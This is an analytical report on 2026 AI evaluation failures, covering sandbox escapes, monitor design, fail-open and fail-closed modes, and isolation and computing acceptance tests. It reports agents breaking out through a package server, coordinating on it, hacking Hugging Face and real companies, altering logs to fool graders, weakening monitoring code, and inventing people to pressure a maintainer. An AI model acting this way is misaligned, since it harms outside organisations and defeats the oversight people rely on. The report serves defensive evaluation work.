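Anthropic began its own search after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents, and two of the affected organisations had not noticed anything until Anthropic contacted them. (It had not yet reached the third.)

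The review missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had used an AI agent to search for runs worth scanning, and the agent overlooked a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Staff came across these transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, and found the incident when they scanned them. A better transcript reader would not have helped, because the original search had not selected these transcripts for scanning.

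Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. The first stage searched for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses and web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) to Claude for review. At half an hour each, human review of these would have taken 4.6 million hours.

The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. This is a useful check, since missing one would have shown that the search was faulty, but it is a weak measure of how many incidents the search misses. A search that missed half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The four were also alike, since they all came from hacking exercises by the same outside partner, and Anthropic knew about all of them before it designed the search.

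The first stage is the most important part to test, because it set aside about 472 million transcripts that Claude never read. It could miss an agent that reached an outside system through an internal service, because the record might show only an internal address. Even if people read a random sample of 3,000 rejected transcripts and found no incident, as many as 0.1% of all the rejected transcripts, or about 470,000, could still contain one.

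The team would learn more by planting test transcripts with many different kinds of unauthorised access and counting how many the search finds. People who don't know how the search works should write these transcripts. The test would cover only kinds of access that somebody thought of, but it would measure a catch rate, and the team could repeat it whenever the search changed.

The search provides decent evidence that incidents like the known four are rare in Anthropic's records. It can't establish that less serious ones are rare, because Anthropic's conclusion covers only cases of similar or worse severity. OpenAI similarly warns in the change log of the GPT-6 Astra system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

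### Monitoring without the agent's cooperation

Mythos 5 may not have been trying to deceive the monitor, since Anthropic found no attempts to evade oversight. The monitor failed anyway because it relied on the agent's account of the situation. A monitor in a safety role has to work when that account is wrong, whatever the reason.

An agent's reasoning is useful evidence when it is candid, but OpenAI's safety overview for Astra says that models of this class could evade OpenAI's monitoring of their reasoning under adversarial conditions. A team therefore shouldn't treat a lack of suspicious reasoning as proof that a session was safe. The finding comes largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade the monitor, and it doesn't show that Astra does so on its own initiative. The risk may mostly concern tasks that need little reasoning. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than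 GPT-5.6 Sol to break security restrictions overall.

The agent also must not be able to alter the record that the monitor reads. In the runs behind the Hugging Face incident, models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to keep the automatic grader from detecting that they had cheated. OpenAI found that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors read. If the only record had been a file the agent could edit, the monitor would have seen only what the agent left in it.

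The same applies to the monitor's code and settings. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that two of its agents had weakened monitoring in code they were editing, though not the monitoring of the agents themselves, according to a company researcher quoted in Arab48's *وكيل ذكاء اصطناعي يحذف نظام مراقبة ثم ينكر ذلك* (2026).

A qualification test can check these conditions. Testers can give an agent a false but plausible explanation for its actions and see whether the monitor still flags those actions. They can also have an agent try to change its logs and the monitor's settings, using the permissions it has in ordinary work, and require every attempt to fail.

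### Failing open and failing closed

Every monitor will be unavailable at some point. A system fails open if the agent can continue while the monitor is down, and it fails closed if the agent has to stop. Similarly, an electric door lock can be designed to unlock or stay locked during a power cut.

A wrong setting can disable a monitor just as a breakdown can. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters did not run on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on its models. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

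The loss of logging made this worse. If blocking fails but the system still logs what it would have blocked, people can review those exchanges later. Here, people could find the suspicious exchanges only by going back to the raw transcripts.

Under OpenAI's rule for pausing, staff should stop the agent unless they can show that the alarm is false, so the rule fails closed when they are unsure. But it only works if somebody answers the page. When OpenAI published its technical report, an unanswered page left the agent running, and OpenAI was still building a way to end an evaluation automatically if nobody responded.

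Failing closed everywhere would disrupt work. If a monitor is unavailable 1% of the time, every agent that depends on it stops for about seven hours a month. Staff with deadlines will ask for exemptions, and an exemption that nobody removes makes the system fail open again. Whether a monitor fails open or closed should depend on its role. A monitor that searches finished sessions can safely be down for an hour if the system keeps complete records and the monitor catches up afterwards. If a monitor is the last check before an agent acts on outside systems, the agent should stop when the monitor is unavailable.

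Operators need to know when a monitoring system has failed, whichever way it fails. A simple check is to send a known dangerous test session through it every hour and treat a missing alarm as a fault. If the monitor breaks at a random moment, the next test session arrives half an hour later on average. OpenAI says it is adding automated probes that regularly test whether its controls are working. The test sessions need to take the same route as real ones, with the same settings. A test session sent straight to the classifier would have raised the alarm every hour, even while the contractors' exchanges were bypassing the classifier.

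## Test environments that were supposed to be isolated

Monitoring matters less if an agent can't reach anything outside its test, so testers usually run agents in a sandbox, a restricted computing environment meant to keep the agents away from outside systems. In 2026, several test environments failed for two reasons. At OpenAI, agents got out by finding unknown flaws in a package server. In environments that the contractor Irregular built for several AI developers, the internet connection was open. ComplexDiscovery, an online publication, calls OpenAI's case a containment failure and Anthropic's experience with Irregular a configuration failure. A connection test lasting a few seconds would have found the open connection, but it could easily have missed OpenAI's problem.

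### The package server's two jobs

Programmers install packages of ready-made code from public registries on the internet, and AI agents often have to do the same on software tasks. OpenAI didn't want agents in its sandboxes to contact the registries directly, so it ran its own copy of Artifactory, JFrog's commercial package server. When an agent requested a package, the server returned a stored copy or fetched one from a public registry.

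A package server's ordinary job is to deliver the right packages quickly and keep working when a public registry fails. OpenAI wanted that reliability and less direct contact with the internet. Because the server had an outside connection and the sandbox did not, the server became part of the barrier between the sandbox and the internet. Its safety role was to fetch approved packages and carry nothing else in or out, even when a capable AI system was trying to make it do so. Years of reliable package delivery are poor evidence that a server can fill this role. A flaw that lets users make the server fetch any web page is minor when an employee finds it, but it gives a sandboxed agent access to the internet.

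Agents were misusing the server before any of them got out through it. On May 8, an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that depended on Google Drive files it couldn't reach. OpenAI had unintentionally made the task impossible. The agent tried to make the server fetch the files and failed. Four days later, another agent left a note on the server asking for a file it lacked. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the server became a message board. They could do this without exploiting a security flaw because OpenAI had given them a shared account that let them store files on the server.

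### From the first escape to the breach

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Reached the internet through the server for the first time | An internal team noticed some forbidden internet access at around this time |
| June 26 | Gained administrator control of the server | |
| June 27 | Scanned the internal network, which set off an alert | Responders traced the activity to a run of the hacking benchmark ExploitGym and advised that it need not stop |
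| July 4–5 | Used the server so heavily that it became unavailable | Investigated, found the takeover and shut the server down |
| July 6–7 | | Brought a rebuilt server online, reported the flaw to JFrog and resumed hacking evaluations |
| July 8 | Reached the internet again through a different flaw | |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face's systems | |
| July 19–20 | Set off another alert | Stopped ExploitGym, cut the sandboxes off from the server and later removed it from the research environment |

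The first shutdown came nearly six weeks after the first escape, following an investigation that began because the server had stopped working. If the agents had put less strain on the server, they might have kept their access for longer.

By June 27, responders knew that agents were using the server as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. But they were investigating a hacking test, where hacking is easy to mistake for normal behaviour. If OpenAI had written down that the server was part of the barrier, the same finding would have meant that a safety device had failed, and the reasonable response would have been to stop the run, whatever the agents were doing.

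An internal team saw the message board in May, and responders saw it in June. But OpenAI says that when staff repaired the server in July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't know about the board or how much the communication between agents mattered.

The agents went to Hugging Face because they inferred that it might host solutions to their tasks. They ran code on 41 of the production worker processes that serve its datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

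### What dedication to a barrier role would have required

Nuclear-style dedication of the package server would have started from the ways it could fail as a barrier, which give a short list:

| Possible failure as a barrier | Property to verify | Acceptance criterion |
|---|---|---|
| The server fetches something from an address the agent chose | Which destinations it will contact | Every request for an address off the approved list fails |
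| Agents use the server to pass messages | What the agents' account can store | Every attempt to store anything fails |
| An agent gains administrator control | What an administrator of the server can reach | Even an administrator can't reach the internet at large |
| The server restarts with different settings | Its state after a fault or repair | All the tests above still pass |

Someone could have checked the second row in a few minutes by logging in with the agents' account and trying to save a file. The server would have failed this check, and OpenAI would have known that agents could use it as a message board before any of them did.

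The first row is harder, because a flaw may let an agent request an address in a way that no tester thought of. EPRI warns that tests alone typically can't verify the reliability of complex software, and a package server is complex. OpenAI's account describes several flaws that agents used between May and July. Anyone who carried out the dedication honestly would probably have refused to accept the server as the only barrier.

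OpenAI could still have given agents packages by copying approved ones onto a server with no outside connection. An agent that took over that server would have gained only the packages on it. But an agent might have needed a package that nobody had copied, and a task that an agent can't complete by permitted means is itself a hazard.

### Why the repair was not requalification

On July 5 and 6, OpenAI removed the shared account from new runs, blocked the parts of the server that contained the known flaw, and limited the kinds of request that agents could make. These repairs were sensible, but they targeted the routes that agents had already used. Qualifying the server as a barrier would have required determining whether it could now keep agents in.

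On the rebuilt server's first day, three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed. About 35 hours later, an agent succeeded. Three failures are weak evidence of isolation even if the attempts are random, since a server that let 60% of them through would still block three in a row about 6% of the time. An agent's attempts aren't random, because it can abandon methods that fail and look for others.

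The model behind the barrier had also changed. Most of the July activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. OpenAI trained it while the message board and the unintended internet access existed. In nuclear terms, the server's service conditions had become harsher, and any earlier evidence about weaker models no longer applied.

The server's record should also have counted against it. Past performance is one of the four kinds of evidence in a dedication, and by July 7 agents had used the server to reach the internet and had taken control of it. A component that has failed twice in its safety role needs a stronger case than it did when it was new. The server's contents also needed checking after each compromise. On July 19, agents running another model found material earlier agents had left there and used it to regain administrator control.

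The flaw that agents used in July was previously unknown, so no test on July 7 could have looked for it specifically. This is a good defence against the criticism that OpenAI's staff patched the server badly, but a weaker one against the criticism that they resumed the evaluations too early. A team can plan for unknown flaws by asking what an agent could reach if it controlled the server completely. On July 7, an agent with that control could have reached the internet.

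### The tasks no model had solved

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and in OpenAI's evaluations no model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of them, or 22%. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% came from this group. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one:

$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47.$$

Agents were also more likely to join the message board when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning.

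The benchmark's creators had warned that some tasks might be impossible, though nobody knows how many of the 198 are. An agent can make progress on a hard task by working on it, but it can only reach a correct answer to an impossible one by a route the testers didn't intend, and a persistent agent will spend its time looking for such routes. Training had sometimes rewarded agents for finding them. One training task required a post on a local website to show a particular time, but the interface had no way to set it. The agent gained control of the machine, changed the time and received the reward.

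Broken tasks usually make scores less accurate, as they did in SWE-bench, but here they also increased the demands on the isolation barrier. It would be better to keep the tasks that a person has shown can be solved than to delete all 198, because a model that suddenly solved some of them would reveal a jump in capability. The rest would be best run, if at all, only in a more heavily isolated environment.

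### Irregular's open connection

Irregular tests unreleased models for several developers. Many of its tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve secret information. In its instructions, Anthropic told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access. Irregular's environments did have internet access, which Anthropic attributes to a misunderstanding between the two companies.

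The three incidents from Anthropic's July review covered six runs. In four of them, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target, then found a real company with the same name and attacked it. It obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. In the fifth run, an internal research model couldn't reach its target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. The sixth was the run in which Mythos 5 published a malicious package. The fourth incident, from January, added a seventh run, in which the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

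The connection was open, so no model had to break through anything. According to Anthropic, neither company knew this until July, six months after the earliest known incident.

Other Irregular customers had the same problem. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on August 4 that one of its models had attacked a real website whose domain matched the name of Irregular's fictional target. OpenAI's models had also been told that they had no internet access. Meta disclosed a case linked to Irregular and said that it involved neither an escape from a secure environment nor an advanced attack, according to *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (ETV Bharat, 2026).

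Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems during tests in May, once by guessing a password and twice with login details it found in public records. *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* (Moon, 2026) traces the breaches to a misconfiguration by the testing partner. The public learned of them only in September, from *The Wall Street Journal*. *How Google Gemini hacked 3 companies during AI safety tests* (Financial Express) reports that Google had seen no need for an announcement because, in its view, its safety measures had worked, since Gemini stopped each time it identified a company as real.

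Gemini's decision to stop was clearly better than carrying on, but it is weak evidence that the test was safe. The model had already gained access to all three companies by then. Anthropic's internal research model also stopped by itself, but it usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran it from earlier points in the same record, so Anthropic thinks the good outcome may have been luck. Google may have done similar checks, but a single stop in each incident isn't enough to tell how often the model would stop.

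Irregular, the contractor, says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that its engineers normally check that a fictional company name doesn't belong to a real company, but this time they missed a little-known website. It says that the publicly disclosed incidents involving its customers come from one underlying issue in a single evaluation scenario, but Anthropic says that each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario. They may be counting differently, but it matters a great deal to a customer whether one environment was open or several.

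Irregular also says that such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. The low rate is reassuring about the models' behaviour, but it also makes watching runs a poor way to test isolation. At a rate of one in 10,000, a team that watched 1,000 runs would have about a 10% chance of seeing an incident. The connection was open the whole time, and a program that tried to load a public web page would have found it on the first attempt.

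### How one false assumption removed several safeguards

The incidents in Irregular's environments were a common-cause failure, caused by the mistaken belief that the environments had no internet connection. Because of this belief, nobody checked that they were isolated. The models' instructions also included this claim, which gave the models a reason to treat real companies as part of an exercise. The belief also made live monitoring seem unnecessary, so staff mostly reviewed samples of transcripts afterwards.

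Better instructions would have helped some models more than others. When Anthropic reran Opus 4.7 with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead with it much less often. Clearer signs that the environment was real made little difference to Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic initially described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values, but later withdrew part of that judgement because it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs. It still believes that none of the incidents would have happened in a properly isolated environment.

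The shared contractor was another common cause of failure. Four developers could reasonably have regarded their tests as separate, but a fault in the contractor's environments affected all of them.

The message board had a similar effect at OpenAI, where each of many sandboxes was meant to contain its own agent. Once agents could exchange credentials and techniques through the server, one agent's discovery could open the other sandboxes as well. On July 9, OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked an agent that tried to reach the internet directly, but the agent then went through the package server. The network controls and the server's restrictions guarded separate routes out, so an agent only had to defeat the weaker of the two.

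Two locks on the same door do add protection, provided that they fail for different reasons. If each of two barriers fails in 1% of evaluations and the failures are independent, both fail together in 0.01%. If a tenth of each barrier's failures come from a shared cause, such as a stolen administrator account that controls both, the figure is

$$0.1 \times 0.01 + (0.9 \times 0.01)^2 \approx 0.11\%,$$

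or about eleven times as high. Making each barrier twice as reliable would then only halve the risk, because nearly all of it comes from the shared cause. It would be better to give the two barriers separate accounts, software and administrators.

### Tests with deliberate internet access

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran 122 tests on seven models in simulated networks. It deliberately gave agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under conditions like those of a human attacker. Agents used this access to target real people and organisations. In 10 of the tests, they took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

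GPT-5.6 Sol took two of the actions in a single run, and Mythos 5 took the other 17. That implies Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. In the most serious case, it tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer, who refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

No agent tried to break out of AISI's sandbox or attack its internal systems, so the barrier between the agents and AISI held, but the agents could still reach everyone else. An isolation test would have detected the open connection, and staff would have correctly explained that it was intentional.

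AISI says that it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced. The agents' instructions named the networks they were allowed to attack and some they weren't, but didn't explain how they were allowed to use the internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. The faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, because some agents behaved the same way when they had what they needed.

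AISI and Irregular both argue that tests sometimes need internet access to be realistic, since real attackers have it. The argument is sound but supports less access than AISI gave. An agent that needs to download tools doesn't need to open accounts, send messages or publish code. Limiting it to a list of download sites would have kept most of the realism AISI says it wanted. A test of whether a model can deceive people online would need more than downloads, but the testers could simulate the people.

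### Acceptance tests for isolation

These cases suggest four tests, each with a pass mark that a team can set in advance.

Before every run, a program starts inside the sandbox with the same account, settings and services that the agent will have, and tries to reach several outside addresses, both directly and through each service. If any attempt succeeds, the run doesn't start. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks its testing partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation. Like a monitor, the program can fail silently, so the testers should first run it in an environment with a known opening to check that it finds it. A connection can also open during a run, so the program should repeat its attempts in a long run, such as one lasting 30 hours.

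**Connection attempts after an assumed takeover.** The testers take administrator control of each service that the agent can reach and repeat the attempts from there. The service passes if they still can't get out. The testers don't need to find a flaw, because the test starts from the point an agent would reach after finding one. OpenAI's package server would almost certainly have failed this test in April, before the first escape. Limiting a service to approved destinations isn't enough to pass if one of them accepts uploads or forwards requests, since an agent could use it to reach others.

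The testers switch off each barrier in turn and check that the others still hold. If removing the package server's restrictions is enough to open the sandbox, that route had only one barrier, even if the team had bought several products. The testers should do this with no real agent running and, ideally, with the whole environment inside a second isolated environment.

Someone demonstrates a solution to each task, using only the permitted tools in the environment that the agent will use. This confirms that the target is switched on and reachable, and would have caught the problem that preceded two of Anthropic's incidents.

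This is how the tests might have turned out:

| Test | OpenAI's rebuilt server | Irregular's environments | AISI's networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection attempts | Might have passed | Fail | Open by design |
| Assumed takeover | Fail | Fail | Open by design |
| One barrier at a time | Fail | Fail | Open by design |
| Demonstrated solution | Unknown for 198 tasks | Probably fail where the target was unreachable | Fail in some runs |

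A test environment shouldn't pass as isolated just because its network connection is intentional. If the team wants a connection, it should state which sites the agent may contact and what the agent may do there, then test that everything else is blocked. It should also justify the connection again for every new model.

Anthropic adds a more direct test, in which the model that the partner is about to evaluate studies the configuration for weaknesses and then tries to escape. It does so under close human supervision, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. An escape shows that the sandbox is unfit for that model, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that the sandbox is secure. To claim with 95% confidence that an evaluation of 1,000 runs has less than a 1% chance of an escape, a team would need about 298,000 independent attempts without one. Repeated attempts wouldn't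 be independent, since the same model may overlook the same opening every time. The takeover test gives a better reason to accept a sandbox than this one does.

### Who checks what

Anthropic wrote in the instructions that there was no internet access, but the environment Irregular built had internet access. Either company could have found the mistake by itself. In a large test with two organisations, each can easily assume that the other has checked.

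A written agreement can prevent this if it names the person responsible and the evidence required for each item. For example, the contractor could run the connection test and send the log, and the developer could run its own version from inside the contractor's environment before putting its model there. The agreement should also specify who compares the instructions with the actual settings, who checks the names of fictional targets, who watches the runs, and who can stop them without asking permission. Having two organisations run the same check helps only if each does it separately. If the developer just reads the contractor's log, a faulty test program will mislead both.

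Irregular says that developers typically expect results within 48 to 72 hours, and that a job involves at least thousands of simulations. Manual checks before each run would be impossible on that schedule. An automated connection test is quick enough, and the takeover test is necessary only when the environment or its services change. A developer that insists on 48 hours is partly to blame if its contractor skips a slower check.

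### What the organisations changed

OpenAI now designs its research environment on the assumption that agents may take over any single service or machine. It requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines, which imitate separate computers, with one layer of network isolation around the sandbox and an independent one around the wider cluster. High-risk runs may not reach the internet, even indirectly, except through a cached access service that specific tasks need. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the remaining supporting services, and building automated tests in which its own models look for weaknesses. This plan directly addresses the mistake of July 7. The cached access service deserves the most attention because it is again both a service that tasks use and part of the barrier.

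Anthropic paused external hacking evaluations of unreleased models, moved its own high-risk tests to stronger sandboxes, and added live monitors. A search of its recent internal evaluations found no case in which a model broke through Anthropic's sandbox software to reach forbidden outside systems. It did find that models had exploited various misconfigurations, though without compromising anything outside.

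Its new rules for partners allow one outside connection by default, to the service that runs the model. Partners must keep the access keys for that service outside the sandbox. They must also phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claiming that there is no access. If the connection turns out to be open, the instruction still applies, but a claim of no access would be false and would give the model a reason to doubt what it sees.

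Anthropic has resumed external evaluations under these rules and requires its partners to commit to them. Like a supplier's certificate, a commitment needs to be confirmed. Anthropic could confirm it by running its own connection test in each partner's environment.

Irregular switched off the affected evaluation, expanded its manual reviews and set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It plans to document each test's setup and assumptions with its customers and to recheck names before every run, because people constantly register new websites. Using names under endings reserved for testing, such as .test, would avoid the problem completely but make the tests slightly less realistic.

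AISI's other evaluations already had detailed network controls. AISI is adding these controls to its simulated networks and will require a justification for any internet access. On October 1, it published an update on its security changes and the remaining work.

Irregular is also writing a white paper on good practice, and OpenAI intends to take part. Irregular knows more than most about how these tests fail, but it also sells them, so it has an interest in standards that its own environments can easily meet. Similarly, companies that sell sandboxes would prefer a weak-to-strong rating scale on which their products do well. A rating would also describe only the product as delivered. The strongest sandbox on the market would not have helped Irregular's customers if someone had left its internet connection open. AISI's guidelines recommend fitting the sandbox to the evaluation, and a single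 rating can't show whether a sandbox suits a particular evaluation.

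## Ordinary processors and serving software under an evaluation

A sandbox's network settings determine whether an agent can get out. The agent's score or a judge's verdict can change with the sandbox's memory limit, the processors it runs on, or the serving software (the programs that receive requests, run a model and return its output). These changes often happen without an error message.

### Different answers at zero randomness

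A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token. Serving software normally picks a token at random according to those probabilities, but at a setting called temperature zero it always takes the most probable one. The same question often still gets different answers at this setting, even though the choice of token is no longer random. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces the main cause to the way servers group requests.

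Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition matters. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the fastest way to divide the sums among a processor's cores depends on the size of the batch. In a large batch, each core can do a whole sum, but in a small one, several cores may share a sum and combine their partial results, which changes the order of addition. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment. An identical set of requests would produce identical outputs, but a single user cannot control the other requests in the set.

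The differences are tiny and matter only when two tokens are almost equally probable. Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They then diverged, with 992 giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

The remedy is to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines rewrote the three kinds of operation in which the order could change, and all 1,000 answers were then identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after one improvement. The improved version took about 60% longer than the standard software, though Thinking Machines had not put much effort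 into speed. The outputs can still change with a different processor or software version.

A judge that writes an explanation before its verdict can reach a different verdict if the explanation diverges early on. This probably affects borderline answers most. Deterministic software would make such a verdict repeatable but no more accurate. Its main value for qualification is that any change in output would mean something in the system had changed.

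Agents have many more chances to diverge, because each action affects what they see next. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified with three models. A model's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature zero.

### Memory and time limits

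Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out through a command line, didn't match the official leaderboard, and that as many as 6% of tasks were failing because of errors in the computing environment. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system guaranteed that amount but stopped any task that exceeded it, even for a moment, while the leaderboard's system let tasks exceed it briefly.

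Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six resource settings, with the same Claude model and the same tasks:

| Limit relative to the recommendation | Infrastructure errors | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| 1×, strictly enforced | 5.8% | Baseline |
| 3× | 2.1% | Within noise |
| No limit | 0.5% | Up 6 points |

Raising resources to as much as three times the recommendation mostly prevented crashes in runs that would have failed anyway. Beyond that, the score rose faster than the errors fell, because agents could use methods that need a lot of memory. On one statistics task, some models start by installing a large set of standard packages, and under tight limits they run out of memory before writing any code. Others write the mathematics from scratch and need much less memory.

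The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic also noticed that scores varied with the time of day, perhaps because the model responds more slowly when traffic is heavy, but didn't measure this formally.

Often only a few points separate the leading models on such benchmarks. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose by six points in the six months before OpenAI's audit, and Terminal-Bench scores rose by the same amount when Anthropic removed the resource limits. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads below 3 points unless the setups are documented and matched. That seems reasonable, though the threshold may be too low, since the largest gap Anthropic measured was twice that.

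### Three faults in a model server

*Quantifying infrastructure noise* concerns the computer on which an agent works, but the computers that run the model can also cause problems. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025.

The first bug sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer texts. Starting on August 5, it affected about 0.8% of the model's requests. A routine change on August 29 caused more requests to be misrouted, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. Routing was "sticky", so if a user's first request went to the wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too.

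The second was a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI processors. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain a Thai word.

The third came from a compiler, the program that translates code into processor instructions. In late August, Anthropic removed an old workaround because it believed it had fixed the underlying problem. The workaround had been hiding a different bug, which sometimes dropped the most probable token from consideration, but only at certain batch sizes and in certain model configurations. The bug could also appear or disappear depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. This fault would be especially bad for a judge, because if "harmful" is the most probable verdict and the server drops it, the next most probable token may well begin the opposite verdict.

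Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and small trial deployments, yet it opened an investigation only in late August, after complaints increased. It gives several reasons for the delay. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a damaged answer can still pass an evaluation. The evaluations were noisy, privacy controls limited engineers' access to the bad conversations, and the symptoms differed between platforms. Anthropic also had no clear way to connect the complaints to particular changes.

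A benchmark can easily miss the first fault. Suppose a model normally passes 80% of tasks but only 40% on the wrong server. Misrouting 0.8% of requests would then lower the overall score by about 0.3 points, while chance gives the score on 1,000 tasks a standard error of about 1.3 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a team comparing two separate tests would need nearly 200,000 answers in each.

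A check for a specific symptom can be far more sensitive than an average score. Thai words should almost never appear in English answers to English questions, so even one is worth investigating. Anthropic has added a check for unexpected characters, along with evaluations that better distinguish working versions from broken ones. It also planned to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, where they can reveal routing faults.

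### Processors that return wrong results

A processor can also miscalculate without reporting an error, so the program continues with the wrong number. Engineers call this silent data corruption. Manufacturing defects and wear are common causes.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population*, tested more than one million ordinary processors at Alibaba Cloud over 32 months and found that 3.61 in 10,000 were faulty. Testing before use caught about 90% of the faulty ones, and the rest failed later. Meta (2025) gives a higher rate for modern hardware, about one fault per thousand devices, and attributes the rise to denser chips in AI accelerators.

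These rates count faulty devices, not corrupted results. *Veritas* (Chatzopoulos, Karystinos and colleagues, 2025) notes that no public data exist on how often program runs in large fleets are corrupted. Some evidence on incidents comes from language-model training. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites Google's observation of one incident every one to two weeks in its TPU clusters. It also cites Meta's figures for training on 16,000 GPUs (graphics processors, which do most AI computing), which work out to about one incident every eight days.

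*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector built at ByteDance that checks calculations during training and slows training by only 0.86%. In 35 million GPU-hours, it found 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs. At that rate, an evaluation that kept eight GPUs busy for 30 days would have about a 1 in 340 chance of an incident.

That average is reassuring for most evaluations, but the risk is uneven. Every incident in the ByteDance study came from a lasting defect, so a team using a faulty GPU may get wrong results repeatedly. At Meta's rate, a monitor running on 10,000 accelerators would have about ten faulty ones. Meta warns that corruption while a model is answering requests can bypass policies on privacy or integrity.

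The defects are hard to reproduce, so a few normal reruns don't show that the hardware is sound. Lei and colleagues trained a small model 50 times on one faulty GPU with identical settings, and only one run diverged. Zheng and colleagues describe a large training run that engineers restarted ten times from the same saved point. The first two attempts went visibly wrong, the next two were normal, and at least four of the other six failed at different steps.

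Standard hardware tests give limited assurance. Zheng and colleagues found that synthetic tests missed more than 60% of defective GPUs, while Lei and colleagues report that vendor diagnostics catch about 70%. The two studies may have covered different tests and GPUs, and both figures can include only defects that somebody eventually found. Defects can also appear as hardware ages. Of the confirmed cases that Zheng and colleagues tracked, only 25% came to light before deployment, and 40% appeared after about a year of use.

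The effect on a model's output is less certain. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, trained models on machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn as faulty and compared the results with training on healthy machines. Most errors in the calculations were small, but the models ended up with different weights, and training sometimes became visibly unstable. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, found effects ranging from harmless noise to lasting damage in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. They limited the harm by detecting suspicious updates and recomputing the latest step.

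*Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) studied models already in use by injecting faults into GPU instructions to see which ones do the most damage. Injection can show what an error does once it happens, but not how often errors cause a real judge to return a wrong verdict. For a short evaluation, silent corruption is probably a smaller concern than memory limits or serving faults.

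### Acceptance tests for computing

Five tests cover most of these problems. A team can set the pass marks before it runs the evaluation:

| Test | Possible acceptance criterion | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs, on different days | The confidence interval lies entirely on the safe side of the threshold | An error that is the same in every run |
| Fixed reference inputs with known outputs | No verdict changes on clear cases, or an exact match if the software is deterministic | A fault that only other inputs trigger |
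| A second machine type | The two types disagree no more often than two runs on the same type | A fault in software that both types use |
| Stated resource limits | Raising the limits further doesn't raise the score beyond noise | Methods that need more than the highest limit tried |
| A count of runs that failed for technical reasons | The decision is the same whether those runs count as successes or failures | Runs that a fault spoiled without stopping |

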